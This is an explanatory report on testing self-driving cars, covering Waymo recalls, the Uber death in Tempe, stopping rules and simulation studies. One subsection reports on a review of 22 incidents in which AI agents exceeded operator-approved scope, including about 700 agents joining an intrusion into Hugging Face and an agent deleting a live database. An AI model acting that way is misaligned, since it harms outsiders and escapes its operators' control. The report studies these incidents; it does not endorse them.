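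Waymo's eight months without a citation could be strong evidence that its cars rarely pass school buses illegally. The company says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If they met 2,000 a week over 20 school weeks, a clean record would put the chance of a violation below about 1 in 13,000 per encounter. This estimate holds only if every violation leads to a citation, and many may go unnoticed where buses have no cameras.

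The January incident also shows that testing whether a repair has removed the fault engineers found is not enough. Even if the corrected software had always given waiting for the bus the proper priority, the agent's wrong answer would still have sent the car past it. To support the hazard claim, a company has to test each way the behaviour could arise, including a mistake by remote assistance. It also has to repeat the tests after later updates, since the original fault came from a change to something else.

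### Roads and weather outside the trial

If the invented company runs its trial in a dry summer, its cars may never meet a flooded road. Waymo's cars met flooding after they had entered service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, on 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that was potentially too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

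Waymo narrowed its operational design domain (ODD) the same day. While it worked on a permanent repair, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Such a restriction can take effect immediately, but it protects the cars only if the company can predict where roads will flood. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

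City driving also cannot stand in for freeway driving. When Waymo opened its driverless freeway service in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, said that collisions would be more severe at higher speeds and that construction and police activity could differ from those on city streets (quoted in Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). The company therefore knew in general where the new difficulties might lie, but its cars still encountered them.

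### Freeway work zones

In the first incidents in Waymo's recall filing, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway work zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

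On 17 June Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars could enter a work zone at speed because the software failed to recognise it, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated the software to recognise work zones better, give them more appropriate priority and slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made more remote assistance available.

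Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* dates the cars' return to July. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes how an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

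On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into active work zones, and said the latest came after corrective actions for the similar incidents in May. Waymo also suspended its freeway rides in other states. It pointed out that the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents".

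Both descriptions can be accurate. Three cars are very few in a service that provides more than half a million trips a week, but workers behind the cones need to know that cars will stay out. They could not have learned of the risk from crash statistics. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that federal data showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix, although the recall filing lists six incursions there. The federal reporting requirement covers crashes, and a car can drive into a work zone without hitting anything.

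Testing a repair can also take many separate work zones, because cars with the same software are likely to behave alike when they meet the same cones. The three cars that entered the same closure near Burlingame show that such failures can come in groups. Suppose that, after a repair, ten of the invented company's cars pass correctly through each of 30 work zones. If all 300 passes were independent, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the chance of failure is below about 1%. If the ten cars at each work zone always behave alike, the company has run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 9.5%.

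Several parts of Waymo's repair, including the reduced speed and the improved response to emergency vehicles, also depended on the car detecting that it might be in a work zone. If detection failed, the car might have neither, and a police traffic break can happen where there is no construction. Engineers therefore have to test the repair when detection fails as well as when it succeeds.

### Safety drivers and extra staff

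Crash records do not include errors by the automation that a safety driver corrects in time. Suppose that in a million-mile trial, the automation makes 100 errors that would each cause a crash if nobody intervened. If safety drivers catch 99% of them, the trial will have about one crash. That is below Waymo's national benchmark for human drivers, which is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Without safety drivers, the cars would crash at about 30 times the benchmark rate.

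Developers can examine every takeover to work out what the car would have done by itself. This recovers some of the missing evidence, but a careful safety driver often takes over before it is clear whether the car was about to make a mistake. Until at least April 2024, Waymo drove on Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. If one of those drivers steered away from a closed lane early enough, Waymo may never have learned whether the automation would have entered it. Waymo's continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel have the same problem.

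Remote assistants can hide faults too. If the agent in Austin had answered "Yes", the car would presumably have waited for the bus, and the automation would have appeared to succeed. The company would have had to examine the request for help to see that the car had relied on the agent's answer.

Trials often have more staff per car than the later service can afford. Suppose the invented company employs five assistants for its 50 trial cars and 20 for the full fleet, and each car asks for help once every two hours. During the trial, each assistant answers five questions an hour. After deployment, each has to answer 25, or one every 2.4 minutes, and will probably make more mistakes. The company could test how assistants perform under that load by leaving one in charge of all 50 cars for part of the trial. Even then, the trial would not show what happens when hundreds of cars ask for help at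 once.

### People who get used to the cars

People may also learn to treat robotaxis differently from other cars, but a short trial can end before this happens. Suppose a resident crosses in front of a robotaxi once a month during the trial and needs 30 crossings before she relies on it to stop. At that pace she would need two and a half years, but the trial lasts less than seven months. With 20 times as many cars, she would reach 30 crossings in about six weeks.

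This could make an unchanged car more dangerous. On a dry road at 30 miles per hour, the car in the earlier braking example needs about 20 metres to stop. If pedestrians step out 25 metres ahead of it during the trial, it stops in time. If they later learn to step out when it is only 18 metres away, it hits them at about 10 miles per hour. The trial would have underestimated the risk to pedestrians even though it measured the braking correctly.

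Adaptation can also make the cars look safer. Atlanta's school district has urged its bus drivers to be especially careful when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop, according to Blad. If a driver keeps the children on the bus until the Waymo has gone, the children are safer, but the car has not improved. Its record could be worse in a city where bus drivers have not received the same advice.

### What trials find that designers did not imagine

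The case for field trials is also strong, because engineers cannot model an interaction they have not thought of. One night in April 2024, a Waymo car returning to its San Francisco depot pulled over in an area closed off by cones. Other vehicles, some with human drivers and some without, followed it in. Six Waymo cars ended up stuck near a freeway on-ramp, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

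The first car could not reroute because the only other route was the freeway, which Waymo's cars did not then use without a human driver. This precaution against freeway accidents helped cause a traffic jam. An engineer could easily have modelled the closed road, the restriction on freeways or the cars behind, but might never have thought to model them together. The combination occurred in real traffic without anyone having to anticipate it.

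Field operation also revealed the school-bus fault before anyone was hurt. In the first known case, on 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Nobody issued a citation, but Waymo's field monitoring detected the event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the conflict in the software, and the company began installing a correction on 5 November.

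This is a good reason to run trials and to record near misses as well as crashes. But a trial that finds no such hazards is not good evidence that none exist. A fleet of 50 would seldom send six cars past the same closure within half an hour, and it would meet far fewer school buses than Waymo's fleet did. Finding these hazards in a trial also exposes people who may not have agreed to take part. In San Francisco, the cars blocked a road, which Waymo's staff cleared within 30 minutes, but cars that enter an active freeway work zone put people at risk, including the workers there.

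## What harm can a field trial do?

A field trial can only show that a system is dangerous by exposing someone to the danger. Suppose a fault in a car injures one person per million miles on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury, the company has to drive 3 million miles, over which the car would injure three people on average. Stopping at the first injury would prevent further harm, but one person would already have been hurt.

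Developers can reduce the risk of harm by using a foam dummy in place of a pedestrian, or a safety driver who can intervene to prevent a crash. Neither removes the risk entirely. A dummy doesn't react to the car as a pedestrian would, so developers eventually have to test the car around real pedestrians, and safety drivers sometimes fail to intervene.

### Who bears the risk

In a trial of self-driving cars, test drivers know the car may make mistakes, and they are trained and paid, although those who need the wage aren't entirely free to refuse. Passengers choose to ride but can rarely judge the risk for themselves. Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers haven't agreed to the risk.

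A trial can injure its staff without any crash. In August 2026, the news site TechCrunch published a review of injury data from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace regulator, on test drivers for Waymo and for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that the data contain at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) explains that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries from 2025. One driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

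Another driver took 175 days off work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. The car may well have been right to protect the children, even though braking injured the driver. Zoox said in its reply that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. But its test drivers told TechCrunch that in July 2026 the cars were still braking too hard, at almost any speed, when the software wrongly detected something on the road.

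Sudden braking also endangers whoever is behind. NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox after two reports that its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcycles ran into the back of them, according to The Washington Times (2024).

Removing the crew protects only the people who would have been on board. During a US Navy trial off California in 2025, one uncrewed boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck, Reuters reported that August. In a separate test some weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and he had to be rescued.

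### Outsiders harmed by tests of software agents

A test of a software agent can affect people far from it. Developers usually run such tests in a closed computing environment, the counterpart of a closed track. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reviews 22 incidents in which agents exceeded, or tried to exceed, what their operators had approved. Twelve occurred in evaluations, which are structured tests of what an agent can or will do. Six occurred in internal tests, three in training or evaluation environments that affected public services, and one in deployment.

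In 20 of the 22 cases, the agent's actions had effects outside the approved scope. The other two were experiments designed to keep any effect inside the test. The outsiders affected included companies, a government statistics portal, a public wiki and people whose images ended up on public hosting sites. In the largest incident, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only incident during deployment, an agent deleted a live database.

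The harm varied greatly, and an unwanted wiki page is much less serious than a break-in. The counts also don't show that testing is more dangerous than deployment. Bouke included only incidents with a primary source, such as a developer's or regulator's report, and developers probably watch their tests more closely than their customers watch ordinary use. Nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing how many tests passed uneventfully.

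Outsiders may also learn of the danger very late, unlike a pedestrian, who has some chance of seeing a test car coming. The event at the Australian statistics portal took place on 18 June 2026. The developer detected it on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September, 98 days after the event.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

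The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at the speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then at different times as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software failed to do so because its classification kept changing, and it had no programming for jaywalkers.

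The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking would only soften an impact, and relied on the safety driver to brake in that case.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which lay near the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

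The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 59 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour. At that speed, a car covers 59 metres in about 3 seconds, so the safety driver could have noticed Herzberg more than 2 seconds later than the software did and still have stopped in time.

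Uber had also removed several protections that might have made up for her inattention. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car had an inward-facing camera, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the safety drivers in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

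The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against inattention as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Blood tests on Herzberg had found drugs that can impair judgement.

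People did walk there, though. Over 24 hours that June, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a stretch of about 500 feet around the site, but a musical event nearby had probably raised the numbers. The central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs directing people to the crosswalk. A developer could have learned all this by visiting the road on foot before sending a car down it.

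Some of these dangers existed only because the car was under test. A customer who bought the same Volvo would have had its emergency braking. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, separates hazards created by testing from those in the product's design, and applies STPA, a method of hazard analysis, to a US Air Force flight test to find both. For a car, the analysis has to cover the safety driver's working hours and the systems engineers have switched off, as well as the software.

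### Why attention fails

The NTSB ruled out the safety driver's licence, experience, knowledge of the system and tiredness as factors in the Tempe crash. It described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that nearly always works correctly.

Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles, and a safety driver covers 150 miles in a shift. She will see an error about once in 67 shifts, or roughly every three months. Between errors, looking away does no harm, and she grows more confident each day that the car can cope. If engineers then make these errors ten times rarer, she will wait more than two and a half years for one, and it will be harder for her to stay alert.

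Even a driver who is watching has to decide whether the car is about to make a mistake. When someone steps into the road far ahead, a car that is working properly may not brake right away, so the driver waits to see whether it will. At 45 miles per hour, the car travels 10 metres in each half-second she waits. If she takes over early, the engineers may find that the car would have braked anyway and ask her to be more patient.

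A company can counter this by putting two people in the car, checking in real time where the driver is looking, and leaving the vehicle's own emergency braking switched on. Uber adopted all three measures after the crash. According to Fortune, it also told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. The software fix helps in that one situation, while the other measures also help with errors nobody has found yet.

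### How many crashes should a company expect?

A company can estimate the harm of a supervised trial before it starts. The expected number of crashes is

H = M × c × m

where M is the number of miles, c is the number of crash situations per mile (those in which the automation would crash if nobody intervened) and m is the share that the safety driver misses.

Suppose the 50 robotaxis in the running example meet 3.01 crash situations per 1,000 miles, a rate taken from a simulation of a driving algorithm. Over a million miles, they would meet about 3,010. If the safety drivers missed 1% of these, there would be about 30 crashes, about nine times Waymo's benchmark of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles for human drivers. To match that benchmark, the safety drivers would have to catch about 99.9% of the crash situations.

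If these 30 crashes were as severe as the human drivers' crashes in Kalra and Paddock's figures, they would cause about 12 injuries, with a one in six chance of a death. They might be milder, since the trial would take place on city streets, but the company should have good evidence before assuming so.

A better car does not necessarily make the trial safer, because a lower c can make the safety driver complacent and raise m. If engineers reduce the crash situations to 301 and she still misses 1%, the company can expect three crashes. But if she now misses 10%, it can expect 30, the same as before the improvement. The company cannot look up m in advance, but it could measure it on a closed track by programming the car to make errors late in a long, dull shift.

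A second person in the car helps most if the two don't lapse at the same time. If each independently misses 1% of situations, both miss only 0.01%, and the expected number of crashes over the original 3,010 situations drops to 0.3. If the second person misses half of what the first one misses, perhaps because the same quiet hour has made both less alert, the expected number drops only to 15.

### When to stop

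A company doesn't have to complete a trial that is going badly. It can set a stopping rule, which specifies in advance which results will end or suspend the trial. At 30 crashes per million miles, the third crash comes after about 100,000 miles on average, so stopping a million-mile trial there avoids about 27 more.

It is hard to stop bad trials without also stopping good ones. If the company stopped at the third crash, it would have a 64% chance of ending a million-mile trial that was only as dangerous as human driving. It could instead suspend the trial if three crashes occur within the first 100,000 miles. This rule would stop a trial at the human crash rate only about once in 200 times, but it would stop the bad trial only 58% of the time. A second check at 200,000 miles, with a limit of four crashes in total, would raise the chance of stopping the bad trial to about 86%.

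The company could find out much sooner that the car is bad by counting the crashes that its safety drivers prevent. At 3.01 per 1,000 miles, the tenth would occur after about 3,300 miles, when the expected number of actual crashes is only 0.1. Even if engineers sometimes misjudge what the car would have done without the takeover, this method exposes people to much less harm than waiting for collisions.

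A single event may be enough to establish that a hazard exists. If a self-driving car fails to respond to a person crossing outside a crosswalk, the company testing it has found a dangerous behaviour and doesn't need more examples before it suspends driving on roads where people cross.

Stopping rules also have to prevent an unsafe car from passing through repeated attempts. Suppose the company restarts its count after every crash and claims success when it reaches a million miles without one. A car that averages three crashes per million miles has only a 5% chance of success on each attempt, but if the company keeps trying, the car will eventually pass, after 19 crashes on average. The company should therefore keep earlier crashes in the record unless it has evidence that a change to the car removed their cause.

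### A model for deciding whether to continue

Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, model this decision mathematically. In their model, a manufacturer chooses every three months how much more testing to do, if any, based on the results so far. It aims to reach a set level of confidence, usually 95%, that its system's rate of hazardous events is below a reference rate.

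The model represents the manufacturer's belief about the event rate by two numbers, α and β. Roughly speaking, α counts events and β counts distance, and α/β is the expected rate. After n more units of distance with k events, α becomes α + k and β becomes β + n. The manufacturer's reward for the quarter is

R = η × S − (1 − η) × k

where S is 1 if the manufacturer has reached the required confidence and 0 if it has not. The number η, between 0 and 1, sets how much success is worth compared with avoiding one event. A computer solves the model backwards. It works out the best choice for every possible record in the last quarter, then uses those answers for the quarter before, and so on to the start.

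If the reference rate is the human benchmark of 3.3 crashes per million miles, one unit of distance is about 300,000 miles. Setting α to 1 and β close to zero assumes almost nothing about the car beforehand. The car must then drive three units, or about 900,000 miles, without a crash to give 95% confidence that its crash rate is below the benchmark, which matches the zero-event bound. One crash raises the requirement to about 1.4 million miles, and two raise it to about 1.9 million.

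Now suppose the company has driven 600,000 miles without a crash. Under the model, the chance of driving the next 300,000 without one is two in three, and the expected number of crashes is 0.5. If this is the last opportunity to test, driving those miles is worthwhile when the benefit of completing them without a crash is more than three-quarters of the harm a crash would do.

If the record is worse than the reference rate, however, a manufacturer that considers only the next round of testing should stop unless it values success at least 1,800 times as much as avoiding one hazardous event, at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the ratio is 25,200. Morton and colleagues consider it unrealistic that a manufacturer would care so little about hazardous events, particularly deaths.

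When several quarters remain, some testing can be worthwhile despite a poor record if the manufacturer has driven little so far or has good reason to expect improvement. It should then test a little and check the results before testing more. Morton and colleagues stress that such cases are rare. In their baseline example, which includes neither expected improvement nor favourable earlier evidence, continuing is never the best choice once the observed rate exceeds the reference. Testing should be heaviest when the record is good but still short.

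The model can also use evidence from simulation or from an earlier version of the system. This evidence may reduce the field testing required if it suggests the system is safer than the reference rate, but it always increases the requirement if it suggests the system is less safe. A regulator could insist on that increase.

A company could misuse the model by choosing optimistic inputs. If it claimed that its next software update would bring a large improvement, the model would recommend more testing even after a bad record. Morton and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to set the expected improvement. Like the simpler mileage calculations, their model also assumes that events are independent and that testing covers the operational design domain evenly.

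Better data helps less with choosing η. The manufacturer sets η according to its own view of what a crash costs, but a pedestrian who might be in that crash would choose a different number. A regulator could set a minimum cost per event, or a limit on expected crashes that applies however much the manufacturer values success.

### Does delay cost lives too?

Caution can also lead to deaths. The NTSB told the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, and it linked the large majority of the crashes to human error. If automated cars would prevent some of these deaths, more people die with each year of delay, although nobody can identify those who would have survived.

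*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compares introducing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, early introduction saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades. The early cars prevent a few deaths each year at first, and driving them helps developers improve the later ones.

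The comparison assumes the cars are 10% safer, which nobody could know from a trial. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles. If automated cars drove a tenth of all American miles, they would save about 370 lives a year if they were 10% safer, or cause about as many extra deaths if they were 10% more dangerous.

One argument for early introduction is that autonomous cars making up a tenth of the country's traffic would cover 51 billion miles in about two months, so the error would be discovered after perhaps 60 extra deaths. That is tolerable only if somebody is then able and willing to take all those cars off the road.

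The argument also depends on how the cars improve. Delaying their introduction slows improvement if developers learn mostly from driving among the public, but less so if they learn as much from simulation, closed tracks and well-supervised trials. Public reaction matters too, since a series of deaths from a hasty introduction could delay the safer cars that were supposed to follow.

There is less reason to hurry a trial than a deployment. Human drivers would cause about 0.01 deaths over the invented company's million trial miles, so even a perfect trial fleet would save almost nobody directly. A slower trial could still lead to more deaths by delaying the later service. If automated cars will one day drive a tenth of American miles and prevent 80% of the deaths on those miles, and a month's delay now pushes all of that back by a month, about 240 more people would die.

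But many precautions cause no delay. Uber could have kept a second person in the car, checked the camera recordings and left the Volvo's emergency braking on without postponing its tests, and the main cost would have been money.

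## What must a model of the decision algorithm cover?

A company can simulate the same collision between a robotaxi and a pedestrian a thousand times without hurting anyone. But it learns about its real cars only if the simulated car makes the same decisions they would, including the bad ones. That depends on the software the simulated car runs and the information it receives about its surroundings.

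### The released software or a faithful substitute

The most reliable choice is to simulate with the exact program that will control the cars. Engineers sometimes use a simplified version because it runs faster or they can analyse it mathematically, but simplifying can remove the fault they are looking for. For example, a model that contained Waymo's rules about school buses but not its new predictions of other road users would have missed the school-bus fault.

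If the company uses a substitute, it should run both programs through the same situations and compare their decisions. The comparison should include many near misses, since two programs that drive identically on an empty road may brake at different moments when another car cuts in.

Testing the parts separately isn't enough either. Driving software often has separate modules for perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do, planning a path and controlling the car. *MoDitector* (2025) explains that an error in one module does not always make the whole system fail, because the modules together can often tolerate it. The number of detection errors is therefore a poor guide to the number of crashes, so the company has to run all the modules together.

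Software that relies on machine learning may also behave differently each time it is run in the same situation. If it crashes in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and three runs have a 73% chance of missing it. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance below 5%.

### Sensing errors and delays

A simulation can give the car a perfect list of everything around it or imitate what the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) would report. A perfect list is useful for testing decisions by themselves, but it omits the errors of a real car, which sometimes detects a vehicle late or loses track of it for a moment.

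Even a brief loss of detection can lead to a collision. In the highway tests reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), cars that stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds hit it in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the software treated it as a new object, which delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds.

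The effect of an error isn't always proportional to its size. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a delay of 20 simulation steps brought the cars about a metre closer together but didn't significantly change the odds of an accident, while a delay of 40 steps tripled them. The effect also depended on which object the errors involved. Making the software miss or imagine the first of three cars on a crossing street raised the odds of an accident about sixfold, but doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter. Other speeds and positions would probably give different numbers, so the company has to test errors in many situations rather than rely on one average error rate.

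Simulated sensors can introduce their own errors. *RECAST* (2026) tested a planner that works from camera images. It kept the planner and the background the same but rendered the other cars in two different ways. The planner avoided collisions in 22.2% of runs with one method and 63.0% with the other. An engineer who had seen only the first result might have tried to fix the planner when much of the problem was in the images.

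### The edge of the operational design domain

Suppose the invented company's operational design domain (ODD) excludes heavy rain, and it starts to rain heavily while its cars are carrying passengers. Each car should then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which normally ends with the car stopped in a stable position.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) divides this response into separate claims. The car has to measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside its ODD, and carry out the manoeuvre. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole response succeeds about 97% of the time. A simulation that begins with the car already pulling over tests only the last step. The Waymo car that drove into floodwater failed at an earlier step, between detecting the danger and stopping.

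Stopping may be dangerous too. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a stopped car is not in a safe state if the remaining risk exceeds the accepted limit. The simulation therefore has to continue after the car stops and include traffic approaching from behind.

Regulators are considering such tests. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists a proposal that would let assessors under the UN rules ask manufacturers for more evidence about situations they had not tested. These could include behaviour at the boundary of the ODD, while leaving it, or outside it.

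### Other road users that react

The other simulated drivers have to respond to the car under test. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), replayed traffic produced many collisions when the test car departed from the recording, and models trained to imitate drivers produced far fewer. But one model that was worse than another at reproducing recorded movements had fewer collisions when the test car did something new, so a closer match to the recordings did not always mean better reactions.

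Simulated drivers can also be too aggressive, because engineers often program them to provoke a crash and make the test difficult. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing simulations for often leaving out emergency responses, such as braking or swerving when a driver notices the danger. Without these responses, a simulation may record a crash that a real driver would have prevented.

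### Importance sampling

Traffic is mostly uneventful, so a simulation that copies it can run for millions of miles without a crash. Importance sampling avoids this by simulating dangerous situations more often and giving each one less weight in the result.

Suppose that a car in the invented company's city meets a dangerous cut-in, in which another car moves sharply into the gap ahead, once in 100,000 miles. Engineers adjust the simulation so that this happens once in 10 miles. Because simulated cut-ins are 10,000 times too frequent, each counts as 1/10,000 of a real one. Over 10,000 simulated miles the car meets 1,000 cut-ins and crashes in 20 of them. The weighted number of crashes is

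20 × 1/10,000 = 0.002

over 10,000 miles, or 2 crashes per 10 million miles.

Without importance sampling, the company would have to simulate 100 million miles to see 20 such crashes on average. The precision of the estimate still depends on how many crashes it observes. With 20, the 95% range is about 1.2 to 3.1 crashes per 10 million miles.

A dangerous situation often needs several unlikely actions in a row. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, calculate the weight of a whole simulated drive as

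W = P(x)/q(x)

where P(x) is the probability of that sequence of events in natural traffic and q(x) is its probability in the altered simulation. For example, suppose a driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking the robotaxi beside her and then a 1 in 100 chance of changing lanes before she notices it. If the simulation raises both chances to 1 in 2, the weight is (0.001/0.5) × (0.01/0.5), or 1 in 25,000.

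The result can be only as accurate as the natural probabilities. If cut-ins really occur once in 20,000 miles, the company's estimate is five times too low. If the simulation never produces a dangerous behaviour, weighting cannot add it to the result.

### The Michigan assessment

Researchers at the University of Michigan have used importance sampling to assess Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driverless cars. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, published in October. The researchers treated the software as a black box, so they did not need to know how it worked. They used two tests, one of particular driving skills and one of whole journeys.

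The first test resembles a driving exam and covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a cut-in or turning left across traffic. To build the cut-in cases, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recordings of real traffic and worked out how hard a car would have to brake in each possible case. They left out cases that needed almost no response and those that no human driver could handle. The other car cut in at a constant speed and did not react to the robotaxi, which makes the test easier to repeat on a track.

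Autoware ran 783 cases across the 14 competencies, three times each. It passed a competency only if it had no collision in any run. It passed six of the 14: cut-ins, following another car, a car drifting into its lane from the same direction, a pedestrian at a crosswalk, a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane, and traffic lights.

| Failed competency | Cases | Runs ending in a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
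| Pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car drifting into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car turning left | 99 | 56% |
| Another car merging into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turning right | 37 | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turning right | 72 | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

A count of passes does not show how widely performance varied between competencies. Autoware nearly always managed the left turn but hit most of the pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. It also passed some competency tests by being very cautious. It overreacted to 81% of cut-ins, which could cause a rear-end collision in real traffic.

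In the second test, Autoware drove laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test site, which has three roundabouts and six junctions with traffic lights. The simulated human drivers sometimes ignored one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, as an inattentive person might. The researchers adjusted these lapses until the simulated crashes resembled those in local records.

At each step, the simulation identified the other car most likely to cause a crash and made its dangerous manoeuvres more probable, while the rest drove normally. To choose that car, the researchers estimated how a human driver would cope in Autoware's place. If Autoware has a weakness that human drivers lack, the simulation is not designed to expose it, and finding it may take many more laps.

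Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 crashes per million miles in the Michigan data. The crashes included head-on, sideswipe and rear-end collisions.

The laps also exposed three faults the researchers had not been looking for. In one, another car edged slightly into Autoware's path in a small roundabout. Autoware planned a way around it and then froze. It froze only when the two cars were in a particular relative position. The developers produced a fix after the researchers reported the fault.

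The second fault was that Autoware did not slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way. It reacted only once they were in its path, which was often too late. The third fault made it stop in the middle of a junction on a green light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights and so expected a car facing a red light to drive through. The Autoware manual already listed this limitation.

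The roundabout fault also casts doubt on the first test, in which the researchers assume that if software passes one case, it will very probably pass similar ones. A fault that depends on the exact position of another car can lie between two cases that the software passes.

### What the Michigan results mean for commercial cars

The track tests were much smaller. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving faced a dummy car turning left and a dummy child crossing away from a crosswalk, both on low robotic platforms. It passed all ten runs, five of each kind. The runs tested two of the competencies that Autoware failed in simulation, but ten successes are too few for a strong conclusion. Even if the runs had been a random sample, the chance of failure could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

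The researchers also put Autoware in a real Lincoln and drove it around Mcity among virtual cars, which reacted to its movements. The Lincoln crashed several times, as in the simulation. In one crash, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but still hit it.

None of this gives a crash rate for a commercial robotaxi. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as systems like Waymo's, and the difference is probably very large. Waymo's cars had 20 contacts of any kind in their first million driverless miles, while Autoware would have about 3,010 crashes over the same distance at its simulated rate. The software is also not new, since Liu, Yan and colleagues had already reported the same crash rate in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025).

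In both the simulation and the Lincoln, the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of other road users, so the crashes came from its decisions. With real sensors it might have crashed more often. The tests covered only daytime driving in dry weather with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The 14 competencies represent crash types that made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, so more than a third were of other types.

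The study is better evidence for the method than for the safety of any car now carrying passengers. It shows that an outside assessor can find serious faults without seeing the code or exposing anyone to danger. A regulator could require the same tests of a commercial system, as long as the company provides a car or a copy of its software.

### Several automated cars at once

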